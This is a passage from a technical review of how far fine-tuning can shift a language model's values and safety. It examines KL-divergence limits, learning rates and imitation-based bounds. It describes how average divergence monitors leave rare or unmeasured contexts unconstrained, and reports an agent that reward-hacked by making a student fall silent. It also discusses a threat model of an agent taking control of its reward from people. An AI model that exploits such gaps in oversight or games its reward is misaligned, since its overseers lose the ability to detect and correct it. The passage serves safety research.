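Shenfeld and colleagues extend this to training in many small steps, and prove that such training converges to the closest model that always succeeds. The proof assumes that the models the network can represent form an exponential family, a mathematically convenient set, which they acknowledge is generally not true of neural networks. Still, a comparison of four training methods on the chemistry task supports the explanation. The two methods that trained on the model's current outputs moved it less than the two that trained on fixed outputs, and it made little difference whether a method also pushed the model away from wrong answers.

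So the closeness in these experiments doesn't come from a limit. Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) ran reinforcement learning with a KL penalty weight of 0.05 and with none. The balance between learning and forgetting was about the same, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. A developer who cites these studies as evidence that a KL penalty preserves a model is crediting the wrong part of the procedure.

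How close the model stays also depends on how far the new skill is from what it already does. Chen and colleagues ran simulations with simple bell curves representing old and new skills, and found that reinforcement learning too began to cause forgetting as the new skill moved further away.

### A weaker correlation

Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. They agree that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, supervised fine-tuning on the three tasks cut the average score on other tasks by 27.8, 38.5 and 36.4 points. Reinforcement learning cut it by 3.4 points after instruction following and not at all after the other two. But across 18 runs of two smaller models, the correlation between forgetting and KL(original‖new)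 was only 0.52.

This figure isn't directly comparable with 0.96 or 0.71, because it is a correlation coefficient, which measures how well a straight line fits, while those are R² values from fitting a curve. Its square is 0.27. Chen and colleagues also pooled three tasks with very different scales of divergence. The supervised runs had divergences of 3 to 48 on general knowledge and about 800 to 1,250 on arithmetic, though the losses were similar on both tasks, so one line cannot fit both groups. Within each task, the published figures give a correlation of 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for each of the other two. Shenfeld and colleagues avoided this problem in their controlled experiment by using one network and one new task. Chen and colleagues' estimates are also rougher because they measured each divergence on only 100 examples.

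The disagreement remains even without the pooling, however. Each task still mixes two models and two broad kinds of training. Reinforcement learning had the lowest divergence and the smallest loss in all six combinations of model and task, which strengthens any correlation between the two. Chen and colleagues also ran two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, one on answers written by a larger model and one on correct answers that the original model had written itself. Between these two, the run with the larger divergence had the smaller loss in four of the six combinations. Divergence separates reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning well, but here it was a poor guide to choosing between two supervised runs, the choice facing the company with its customer-service dialogues.

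The smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points after training on general knowledge with correct answers it had written before training began, more than it lost with the larger model's answers. If the argument about own outputs is right, training on its own answers should have caused little forgetting. A likely reason for the loss is that the model changes during training while the answers stay fixed, so they eventually stop matching what it would write. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing. This method takes less computation than full reinforcement learning, and a company could use it for any task where it can tell good answers from bad ones.

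### Learning rates, steps and adapters

Studies of fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also measure the loss of safety behaviour directly, usually as the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. They partly support the practical view, since gentler training settings generally do less damage.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass through the Alpaca instructions raised its harmful rate from 0.3% to 23.6%, at a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 16 (the number of examples processed before each update). At a learning rate of 0.00005, the harmful rate was 46.4%. Larger batches reduced it to about 16% at the lower learning rate and 32% to 34% at the higher one, but in every setting it was still at least fifty times the original rate.

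Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, make the strongest case that poor settings cause much of this damage. They fine-tuned the same Llama model on Dolly, another set of harmless instructions. With standard settings, the model gave unsafe answers to 15.96% of prompts in the AdvBench benchmark. Tuning the learning rate, batch size and number of steps reduced this to 4.62%, and using a low-rank adapter reduced it to 3.72%, while the model's score for following instructions held up. Tuning also reduced the rate of unsafe answers from 63.46% to 13.27% for a Qwen model and from 49.04% to 18.27% for a Phi model.

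On WildJailbreak, a set of requests disguised to get past refusals, the improvement was much smaller. The Llama model gave unsafe answers to 57.5% of them with standard settings, 48.9% with tuned settings and 44.4% with an adapter. The comparison leaves out the original model, so part of the failure may predate the fine-tuning. The tuned model and the adapter also did worse on complicated but harmless requests, scoring 74.8 and 73.3 against 80.5 with standard settings. A developer who tuned the settings using only undisguised harmful requests would have overestimated the model's safety.

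Kim and colleagues also tried L2 regularisation, a penalty on the weights borrowed from research on continual learning. It reduced the unsafe rate only from 15.96% to 14.42% on Dolly and had no effect on Alpaca. Keeping a running average of the weights during training lowered the rate to about 2.7% on Dolly. Both methods restrain the weights, so restraining them doesn't by itself determine how much safety the model keeps.

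A small learning rate limits how well a model learns a demanding new task. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three models on seven ordinary tasks at learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002. The higher rate reduced safety more on most tasks but usually gave better accuracy, so a developer who selects settings by accuracy will tend to pick the more damaging ones. Chen and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning at a low learning rate caused less forgetting but did not reach the same performance, even with more epochs. Kim and colleagues saw little loss of performance, perhaps because they judged usefulness by a general chat benchmark rather than by accuracy on a specific task. Safety can still fall substantially at the lower rate, as it did for Mistral-7B, which already complied with 65.5% of harmful requests before fine-tuning.

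The number of steps seems to matter less than the theoretical limit on how far the weights can move would suggest, since that limit grows in proportion to the number of steps. In the 2023 study, harmful rates were 16.1%, 16.7% and 13.0% after one, three and five epochs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that further epochs either increased the harm or left it unchanged. Most of the damage seems to happen early. The choice of data can also matter more than the amount. When Kim and colleagues trained on 50,000 examples from ORCA, a third harmless dataset, the unsafe rate was only 0.19%.

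The evidence on adapters conflicts. Kim and colleagues' result is favourable, but in *Skin-Deep* (2026), training an adapter on ten harmless examples raised compliance with harmful requests from at most 4% to at least 94% in five models. Fraser and colleagues combined an adapter with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 64, all cautious choices, and still found a substantial increase in harmful answers for every model and dataset. An adapter reduces the number of weights that training can change, but these results show that changing those weights is enough to remove most refusals.

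Two studies suggest that the direction of an update explains some of this variation. *AsFT* reports that moving a model's weights along the line between their values before and after safety training preserves safety, while moving them at right angles to that line quickly destroys safety. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples chosen to conflict as little as possible with safety training did less damage than fine-tuning on the most conflicting ones. For one model, the attack success rate was 54.2% instead of 83%. But the rate stayed above 52% in every condition, so avoiding the worst directions was not enough to keep the model safe.

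Fraser and colleagues ran the experiment that most closely connects these findings to *RL's Razor*. They kept the questions in Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the human answers with answers from the model they were about to train. The procedure was otherwise the same, and the resulting models were far less harmful than those trained on human answers. On Dolly, the first epoch made the model slightly safer than it was before training, but later epochs reversed this. So the difference between the training answers and the model's usual answers seems to matter more than the training procedure.

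### From lost skills to values

None of these experiments was designed to measure values. The closest measure in *RL's Razor* is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions and is one of six benchmarks used to represent the model's earlier abilities. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets among the other tasks they tested for forgetting, but they compared divergence with an average over five tasks. That average would not change if one safety score fell by 10 points and the other four scores each rose by 2.5.

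The safety studies come closer to measuring values, because what a model refuses is part of its values. But they mostly test direct requests for harmful help, and a model can refuse these while its aims change in other ways. Some changes in refusal may also be fairly shallow. A model that has learned to start every reply with an answer could stop refusing without any change in what it pursues over a long task, and a benchmark that counts refusals would give the same result if those aims had changed too.

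There is direct evidence that skills are a poor stand-in even for refusals. Kim and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to a model's weights. At a certain level, the model had stopped refusing, while its instruction-following score was declining only slowly. A developer who tested only the model's skills would have seen little wrong. The regularity in *RL's Razor* concerns the loss of skills that this developer would have been testing for.

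One measure of values also can't substitute for another. Fine-tuning on Alpaca barely changed the stance on immigration that Bhatia and colleagues measured in a Llama model, but it raised Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate of harmful responses from 0.3% to at least 13.0%. The models and methods differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a questionnaire about political stances could plausibly show almost no drift in a model that had stopped refusing many harmful requests.

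### Why the regularity is not a bound

A bound would hold only if every model with a small divergence lost little, but *Retaining by Doing* reports exceptions. On general knowledge, the smaller Qwen model lost 14.0 points at a divergence of 3.0 when it trained on its own earlier answers, while the Llama model lost 0.3 points at a divergence of 4.1 with reinforcement learning on the same task. On arithmetic, the Llama model reached a divergence of 70.6 with reinforcement learning and had no loss.

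The same figures partly support the practical view. If they are in nats for whole responses, as their size suggests, 16 of the 18 runs exceed 2 nats, beyond which Pinsker's inequality rules nothing out. Yet no reinforcement-learning run lost more than 1.6 points. Models can therefore stay close in practice even where the theorem gives no guarantee. But the theorem does not explain why they stay close, so a developer cannot use it to predict when they will stop.

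The regularity describes training that had some ordinary purpose, so it is little guide to what happens when someone chooses data to push a model towards harm. Experiments with KL penalties and harmful data address that case. Shenfeld and colleagues also measured divergence on the new task, because nobody can list all the old ones. This makes the measure practical, but the prediction for every other context is based on past runs, and a disposition that none of their benchmarks tested could have changed in any of those runs.

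On this evidence, the company in the example should choose among versions that handle customers equally well by favouring training on answers the current model wrote, then a low learning rate. It can treat an unusually large divergence as a warning, but it can't assume the old 2% figure holds for the new model. Fraser and colleagues trained a small Llama model on Dolly several times, changing only the random seed, and after four epochs the share of harmful requests it fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. The company therefore has to test the model it plans to release, even if it has already tested another trained with the same settings.

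## The view that an average limit leaves rare contexts open

Critics of average limits object that some contexts matter greatly for values but rarely arise, such as a request for help with a weapon or a chance to act without supervision. These contexts add almost nothing to the average that developers usually limit. The critics accept the inequalities behind the guarantee, and they need not dispute the measurements behind the practical view.

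### How much an average permits

Suppose a developer caps the average of KL(new‖reference) at e nats over some distribution of contexts. Let one kind of context make up a share d of that distribution, and let k be the average divergence within it. Divergence is never negative, so small values elsewhere cannot offset a large k. The product d·k is therefore at most e, which gives

k ≤ e/d.

A model reaches this cap by changing only in that kind of context. With e = 0.001 nats and d = one in a million, the cap is 1,000 nats. Making a one-in-a-billion response practically certain requires a change of only ln(10⁹), or about 21 nats, in that context. Averaged over all contexts, this is 0.000021 nats, about 2% of the limit. The model could adopt such a response in 48 kinds of context, each as rare as this one, and still meet the limit.

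The company in the example has a reference model that complies with 2% of harmful requests. The table shows how high that rate can rise if the average divergence is at most 0.001 nats.

| Harmful requests as a share of measured prompts | Cap on divergence for those requests (nats) | 2% compliance can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.01 | 4.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 10.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 43% |
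| 1 in 3,900 | 3.9 | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 100% |

Customer-service dialogues could easily contain fewer than one harmful request in 3,900. If the company measured divergence only on such dialogues, a model that complied with every harmful request could pass.

A limit on KL(reference‖new) again gives less protection, since raising a response's probability from one in a billion to 99% adds only about 4.6 nats. A developer also can't assume that limiting one direction limits the other equally. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both during reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. A stronger penalty on KL(new‖reference) reduced it drastically, while KL(reference‖new) fell much more slowly.

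Total variation is a worse choice than KL divergence for an average limit. If the average total variation is at most 1%, the model can change completely in any kind of context that makes up 1% or less of the distribution, however unlikely its new behaviour was before. By contrast, KL divergence is larger when the new behaviour is something the reference model seldom does. Cohen and colleagues prove that when an agent maximises its expected reward under a cap on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are those that are best for the reward, even if the reference is a perfectly trustworthy person. If the reward is wrong and its best actions are harmful, the agent can shift probability from safe actions to harmful ones without exceeding the cap.

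The factor 1/d also appears in research on risk. Some methods judge a policy by its average result over the worst share α of outcomes, because an ordinary average can hide rare disasters. *RAMAC* (2025) derives a bound on this average in which the mismatch between the new policy and the policy behind the training data is multiplied by 1/α. For the worst 1% of outcomes the factor is 100, so a mismatch that looks negligible overall may be disastrous in those outcomes.

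In practice, developers estimate the average from a sample, which may not contain the rare context. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that a batch of B outputs from the original model misses an event of probability μ with probability (1−μ)ᴮ. For a one-in-a-million event and 100,000 outputs, this is about 90%. A penalty based on such a batch therefore usually contains no direct information about how the model has changed within the event. For one of the events studied, a penalty of this kind did not stop the trained model from concentrating on a narrow set of outputs within the event.

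### Sampling rare contexts on purpose

Developers choose the distribution on which they measure divergence, so they can give a rare context a larger share. If the company makes harmful requests 10% of its measurement set and keeps the average at 0.001 nats, compliance with those requests cannot rise above 4.3%. Adding such prompts is easy because measuring divergence requires the two models' probabilities but no correct answers. This is probably the best reply to the concern about rare contexts when the company already knows about the danger.

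A developer can also use training to find examples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* trains a second model to produce a rare event more often, then reweights its outputs to estimate how often the original model produces the event. Applying the penalty to the second model's own outputs gave feedback at every step. In one comparison, the estimate was 98% of the event's probability with one direction of the divergence and 94% with the other.

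Deliberately sampling harmful requests moves the problem to narrower contexts. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the harmful requests in the company's new measurement set uses a particular phrase. Those requests make up 1 in 100,000 of the whole set, so the cap on their divergence is 100 nats. The company could add more requests with that phrase if it knew the phrase mattered, but it can't do this for situations nobody has thought of, and a claim about values covers those situations too.

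### A context that the measurement leaves out

If a context has no weight in the measured distribution, d is zero and the average puts no limit on it. This can happen without an adversary or an unusual event. In Latif and colleagues' comparison, the measured contexts differed from the ones that mattered by a single instruction.

Researchers trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, to refuse harmful requests, using reinforcement learning on 800 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones. Every training prompt came with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) that told the model to decide whether the request was safe and to refuse if it wasn't. A penalty with weight 0.04 discouraged divergence from the released model. The penalty was computed only with the safety instruction present, so it never measured how the two models differed without it. People who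 download an open model may leave the instruction out, so the researchers also left it out of the final test.

The logged divergence, averaged per token, stayed below about 0.0019 nats throughout. Responses averaged roughly 750 to 790 tokens, so the divergence of a whole response could have been about 1.5 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, that allows a behaviour's probability to change by up to 87 percentage points, so the log supports only a weak bound even with the safety instruction present.

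The logged figure is also a biased estimate of the KL divergence. During training, the model sampled tokens at a reduced temperature, which favours likely tokens, and only from the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability. But the logged figure uses the models' unmodified probabilities. The run therefore never sampled the least likely tokens, which may include those that would begin a response the model almost never gives.

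With the safety instruction, the average reward on validation prompts rose from about 0.85 at step 50 to 0.91 at step 150, the checkpoint tested. This improvement didn't detectably carry over to plain chat without the instruction, where the trained model gave unsafe responses 15.2% of the time, compared with 15.4% before training. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 1.6.

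However, another behaviour may have changed. On 200 maths problems, accuracy fell from 93% to 88%, and the trained model gave no final answer to 49 problems, compared with 23 to 26 for the original and two differently trained versions. The drop in accuracy was borderline significant (p = 0.052) and only one model was trained this way, so it may be due to chance. If the drop is real, the penalty did not prevent a noticeable change outside the contexts it measured.

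The unsafe rate barely moved in this run, so the run doesn't show that harm can increase a lot while the logged divergence stays small. It does show that someone reading the log could not have told whether such an increase had occurred.

### Cheap movements of the weights

The same arithmetic explains why some changes to the weights add so little to the measured divergence. Suppose a change causes a divergence of 0.5 nats in a kind of context that occurs one time in a million, and none elsewhere. It adds 0.0000005 nats to the average, so a penalty with weight 0.04 lowers the reward by 0.00000002. In the run by Latif and colleagues, a change that affected outputs only when the safety instruction was absent would have incurred no penalty.

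People who hold this view contrast an average limit with anchoring the weights. An anchor penalizes a given distance equally in every direction, so it also restrains movements that have no effect on the training prompts. Its protection doesn't depend on which contexts the developer sampled, although the resulting bound still has an unmeasured constant.

The reward comes from the same prompts as the penalty, which reduces the danger from directions with zero penalty. If moving the weights in some direction has no effect on the model's outputs for those prompts, it cannot change the reward either, so the reward's gradient is zero in that direction. Directions that affect the training outputs a little and other outputs a lot are more worrying, because moving the weights along them can increase the reward while the penalty reflects only a small part of the effect. Optimisers that rescale the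 gradient separately for each weight can also add movement that the gradient alone would not cause.

### Chance and optimisation

Supporters of the practical view point out that training need not find the worst model that a limit allows. This matters for a proposal to deploy AI systems gradually, allowing each new model slightly more divergence from a model known to be safe. Such a limit may protect well against random changes but poorly against a process that searches for the most damaging change it allows, because the danger can lie in a very small part of the model's behaviour.

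Suppose there are a million equally common kinds of context and an average divergence limit of 0.001 nats. If training spreads the divergence evenly, a response that started with a one-in-a-billion probability cannot rise above about 1 in 10,000 in any kind of context. If training instead concentrates the divergence in a few kinds, the same limit allows the response to become certain in as many as 48 of them.

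An attacker who chooses the training data could concentrate the divergence in rare contexts. A faulty reward could do the same if it gives high scores to some rare behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless customer-service dialogues involves neither, but the company has to confirm this by checking its data and reward, because it can't tell from the size of the divergence.

A KL penalty also differs from a cap on the average, because changing behaviour less in one context does not allow a larger change in another. The reward from a context and the penalty for changing behaviour in it are both proportional to d, the share of cases in which the context occurs, so d cancels out. If training could adjust each context separately, it would make a change wherever the extra reward exceeded the weight β times the divergence. With rewards between 0 and 1, behaviour could then diverge by at most 1/β nats in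 any context.

At β = 0.04 this limit is 25 nats, which still allows very large changes. Making a one-in-a-billion response certain incurs a penalty of 20.7 × 0.04 = 0.83 units of reward. If that response earns 1 and every other response earns 0, its probability rises to 98.6% under the formula from Cho and colleagues. The argument also depends on training reaching the best model in every context. Real training may never sample a rare context, and updates made for other contexts can change the model's behavior there through shared weights.

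### Rewards with extreme errors

A reward with no upper limit can make rare behaviour much more attractive. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the training reward as the sum of a response's true usefulness and an error. They study the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential function.

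They prove that if the reward under the reference model is heavy-tailed, some model achieves an average reward above any chosen target while its KL(new‖reference) stays below any chosen positive limit. They construct this model by choosing a very high reward t and raising the probability of responses that score above t until these responses alone bring the average to the target. As t increases, the model needs to produce them less often. With a heavy tail, they are also common enough under the reference model that the KL shrinks towards zero.

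The table shows this calculation for a target of 10. A response from the reference scores above t with probability t⁻³ in the heavy-tailed case and e⁻ᵗ in the light-tailed case.

| Reward threshold t | How often responses must exceed it | Divergence, heavy tail (nats) | Divergence, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

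In the last heavy-tailed case, the model behaves like the reference in all but about 1 in 100,000 responses. Its average reward is very high, but its true usefulness is about the same as before, because the rare responses score highly only through errors. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. They show that the result holds for language models when the reward depends only on the finished text. But if usefulness and error are independent and both light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the model's usefulness without limit.

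They found little sign of heavy tails in the reward models they tested. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model with one of the two. Most results looked light-tailed, although one set of random sequences was ambiguous. They also searched directly for text with an extreme reward. Using the highest-reward text they found in 1% of responses would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The tests do not show that a KL penalty will work, because the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts and they expect that errors in practice are not independent of usefulness.

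They also say that the low-divergence models in their proof are only one family of high-scoring models, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Under an ordinary penalty, they think it more likely that reward and divergence will both grow large, and then true usefulness might grow as well. They are more pessimistic about a cap on divergence. Once some responses receive enormous rewards by exploiting errors, making those errors more extreme can raise the average reward without increasing the divergence. Giving up some quality elsewhere then yields a higher average reward than exploiting the errors less often.

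A bounded reward prevents this failure. If a program awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, no answer can earn a reward of a million. But bounding the reward can cause other errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, which would then have no incentive to take account of the largest gains and losses.

### A reference model that imitates someone trustworthy

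Cohen and colleagues use a worst-case limit, which also covers the rare contexts that an average limit can miss. But they prove that this limit can still fail to constrain a model in unprecedented situations if the reference model only imitates a trustworthy person.

In their analysis, the imitator is an ideal Bayesian learner. It considers every computable model of how the person might behave and starts with more weight on models that have shorter programs. It increases the weight of models that predict the record well, and its own prediction is the weighted average of theirs. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x, U the goal that the agent maximises, and E an event that has never happened before. When E occurs, let V* be the highest value of U that the agent can expect. Theorem 1 says that for any value v below V*, there is a policy π whose expected value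 exceeds v and which satisfies

KL(π‖ξ) < [c + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h))] / ln 2.

Here ξ is the imitator, h is the history so far, ξ(h) is the probability the imitator gave to that history, and c is a small constant. In words, if the goal, the event and the product v·ξ(h) all have short descriptions, the agent can pursue the goal almost perfectly after the event while staying close to the imitator, no matter how safely the person behaved.

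The proof starts with any model of the person that has predicted the record well, and adds an instruction to its program to pursue U if E has happened. The edited model makes the same predictions as the original until E happens, so no earlier evidence can favour one over the other. The edited model starts with less weight only because its program is longer. If the instruction adds Δ bits, the edited models together hold at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight, so the imitator must give at least that much probability to the pursuit of U after E. An agent that always pursues U after E therefore diverges from the imitator by at most Δ · ln 2 nats.

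If the addition takes 100 bits, for example, this argument gives a total of at most 69 nats, and the looser formula in the theorem gives 144. The total covers the agent's whole remaining life, so 69 nats spread over a million tokens averages about 0.00007 nats per token. A developer who looks at this average could conclude that the model had hardly changed, even though it had switched permanently to a new goal.

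Near-perfect pursuit of a goal is dangerous only if the goal is wrong. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that maximises its total reward in the real world, and assume that it could secure the maximum permanently only by taking control of the reward away from people. On that assumption, a limit that allows near-maximal reward is unsafe. The theorem does not establish this assumption about the goal and the environment.

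More data about the person helps little. The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound, and it matters only because a longer record leaves fewer simple events that have never happened. The complexity of the simplest event still to come provably grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm. A limit that would have to be tight early in training can therefore loosen only extremely slowly.

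### An experiment with a silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to write the teacher's lines in a conversation, while the original Mixtral wrote the student's. A separate model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and these scores were the agent's reward. The original Mixtral was also the agent's reference model.

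They first tried a fixed KL penalty per token but could not find a weight that worked. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this also stopped the agent from learning. They therefore built a cap into the agent's network that limited the total KL divergence to 10 or 20 nats over an episode of 256 tokens.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. In response, the student said nothing, and each empty reply earned a reward of 0.5 for its neutral tone. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the episode. It used most of the 20 nats at the start, because once the conversation was silent, the original Mixtral predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent moved towards the same strategy but couldn't reliably keep the student silent.

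A behaviour that takes 10 nats to make certain has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the reference. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that share of real training conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly said nothing to a student worried about being a bother. If they are right, the agent was much further from real teachers than from Mixtral. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it chose the original model's teacher over the agent with the 20-nat budget in 88.7% of cases, and over the one with the 10-nat budget in 84.7%.

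They also lengthened the episodes without increasing the total budget. This lowered the average divergence per token, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. They conclude that developers should track the total divergence instead of the average per token.

The experiment supports only some steps of the theory. It shows that a small divergence from an imitator is enough for an agent to adopt a simple behaviour that the people imitated would probably not show. It did not involve an unprecedented event or confirm that policies with nearly maximal reward tend to be simple. Silence is a simple strategy, but not because it is the best one for the reward. Training also didn't always find the exploit fully. One of the four agents with a 10-nat budget earned much less reward than the others, and the reported results exclude it as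 insufficiently optimised.

### Whether imitators are uncertain in new situations

The theorem depends on the imitator staying uncertain in new situations, but real imitators can become more certain instead. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) fitted neural networks to expert demonstrations of simulated robot tasks. The networks' predictions became more certain away from the demonstrations, where the networks had less evidence.

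An over-certain reference makes the KL penalty much stronger. These policies draw actions from a bell curve. If two curves have the same standard deviation σ and their means differ by m, their KL divergence is m²/(2σ²). With m = 0.5, reducing σ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the divergence from 12.5 to 1,250 nats. The agent would then have great difficulty departing from the reference, the reverse of the problem Cohen and colleagues describe.

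An over-certain reference can still be unsafe, because the penalty holds the agent to predictions that may be poor. Rudner and colleagues found that over-certainty also made learning slow and unstable. They instead used a reference that becomes less certain further from the demonstrations, which improved performance on the robot tasks. But this also loosens the penalty in unfamiliar states, giving an agent with a faulty reward more freedom there. These robot policies are very different from language models, and in the Mixtral experiment the reference assigned silence enough probability for the agent to exploit it. A given language model's uncertainty in a particular new situation has to be measured.

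### A reference model that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference model instead of the limit. Their cautious imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person for help.

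Suppose two models of the person are plausible. One assigns probability 0.9 to the person answering a request and 0.1 to refusing, and the other assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The cautious imitator answers with probability 0.6, refuses with probability 0.1 and asks for help with probability 0.3. If either model assigns an action zero probability, so does the imitator, and any finite limit on KL(new‖imitator) then rules the action out.

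If the correct model of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. A new model within b nats of the imitator is therefore also within b nats of the person, even in unprecedented situations. This inference fails for an ordinary imitator. The agent's chance of asking for help tends to zero over time, because the sum of the cubes of these chances is finite.

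Keeping the correct model in the set may require the imitator to ask for help very often at first. For the correct model to always stay in the set with at least 99% probability, the threshold for dropping a model must be below 1% of the correct model's starting weight. If that weight was 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the threshold must be below about 8 × 10⁻³³, so the set could include very many strange models. Each extra model can only lower the imitator's probabilities, which makes it ask for help more often.

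Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the method could also limit how far an agent surpasses human ability, and that someone must be available to answer the agent's questions. Their exact imitator is impossible to compute in practice, and they had no tractable approximation to test. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step towards one. However, they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers every important way the person might behave.

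## The view that no theory links update size to value change

Suppose the company with the customer-service model has to state how far fine-tuning could have moved the model's values. It knows the learning rate and the number of training steps, but it would need a theory to calculate an upper limit on the change in values from them. People who hold the most sceptical of the four views say that no such theory exists, and that the existing results do not amount to one.

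A ceiling of this kind would take three steps, and each step multiplies the previous result by a constant.

| Step | Formula | What someone would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings to weights | distance moved ≤ α · Γ · T | Γ, the length of the longest update direction |
| Weights to outputs | change in outputs ≤ L · distance moved | L, the Lipschitz constant |
| Outputs to values | change in values ≤ C · change in outputs | C, and a scale on which to measure values |

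Here α is the learning rate and T is the number of steps. The first two formulas come from published work. The last is hypothetical, and sceptics see it as the missing part of the theory.

### From the learning rate to the weights

The first step is the least problematic. Latif and colleagues assumed a value of Γ without measuring it, but a developer who has the weights from before and after training can do without Γ by subtracting one set from the other. Some training methods also limit the size of each update in advance. With Muon, a recent optimiser, each step moves a weight matrix by no more than the learning rate, as Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) explain in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They measure that movement as the largest factor by which the change in the matrix can stretch an input vector.

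The formula also assumes the worst case, in which every update points the same way. If the updates were independent random noise, the typical distance would grow with the square root of the number of steps, so 150 steps would move the weights about 12 times as far as one step. Real updates fall between these extremes. Anchoring the weights to their starting point can stop the distance from growing without limit. With the settings Latif and colleagues used, the weights could never move further than 0.1Γ, however long training continued. But a stronger anchor is not always safer, because at their learning rate, an anchor strength above 4,000 would make each correction overshoot by more than the last.

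### From the weights to the outputs

Latif and colleagues' bound on the unsafe rate in plain chat is an example of the second step. Their settings keep the distance within about 0.053Γ. The bound would therefore keep the rate from changing by more than 2 percentage points if the product L · Γ were below about 0.38, but would rule out nothing if the product were above about 19. They measured neither constant, so they cannot say which case applies. They also note that the bound limits improvement as much as deterioration and is "not a safety certificate".

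Whether L exists depends on how the model chooses its words. If it samples from its probabilities, the unsafe rate changes smoothly with the weights. If it always takes the most likely token, a tiny change in the weights can put a different token in first place, which may change the rest of the answer, and no finite L bounds such a jump.

Latif and colleagues found this sensitivity by accident. They tested the same OLMo 3 model twice with the same prompts, choosing the most likely token each time. Only 63% of the responses on one benchmark were identical in the two runs, and 55% on another. The measured unsafe rate on the first benchmark was 3.0% in one run and 3.9% in the other. The weights had not changed, so small numerical differences are the likely cause.

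Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, prove a bound that uses the learning rate directly, for a training method they designed. At each step, the method compares the fine-tuning gradient with the gradient of a safety loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to a refusal it should make. If the two gradients conflict, the method removes the part of the update that lies along the main safety directions.

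An update at right angles to the safety gradient has no first-order effect on the safety loss. What remains is curvature, which the theorem limits with a smoothness constant, the most that a gradient can change per unit change in the weights. If C is this constant for the safety loss and D is the same constant for the fine-tuning loss, the expected rise in the safety loss over T steps is at most

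C · η · (fall in the fine-tuning loss) + ½ · C · D · η³ · T · σ²,

where η is the learning rate and σ² measures the noise in the gradients. For a given fall in the fine-tuning loss, a lower learning rate makes the first term smaller. This is close to what the company wants.

The size of the bound depends on C, which the theorem assumes is finite but gives no value for. At the learning rate of 0.00002 that Zhang and colleagues used, a fall of 1 in the fine-tuning loss contributes 0.00002 · C to the bound. This contribution is below 0.1 only if C is under 5,000.

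The theorem also makes two assumptions that the method doesn't fully meet in practice. It assumes that the projected update has no first-order effect on safety, but the method estimates the safety directions from a single refusal and keeps only the largest. In the Llama model studied, the ten largest directions accounted for 85% of the squared length of the safety gradient. An update can still have a first-order effect through the remaining 15%, and the formula has no term for it. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, which rescales the update separately for each weight and can leave it no longer perpendicular to the safety directions.

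Ordinary fine-tuning on database code raised the success rate of attacks on the Llama model from 1.5% to 28.5%, while with the projection the rate was zero. This is good evidence for controlling the direction of updates but little evidence for the bound, because a method can succeed for reasons that its theorem does not capture.

A third route goes through KL divergence. *SAFE-DRIFT* starts from the Fisher-information approximation given earlier, ½uᵀFu, computed on a chosen set of reference prompts. If this quantity is at most ρ and the weights move no further than ε, the expected increase in the probability of any set of bad outputs is at most

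√((ρ + Mε³/6)/2).

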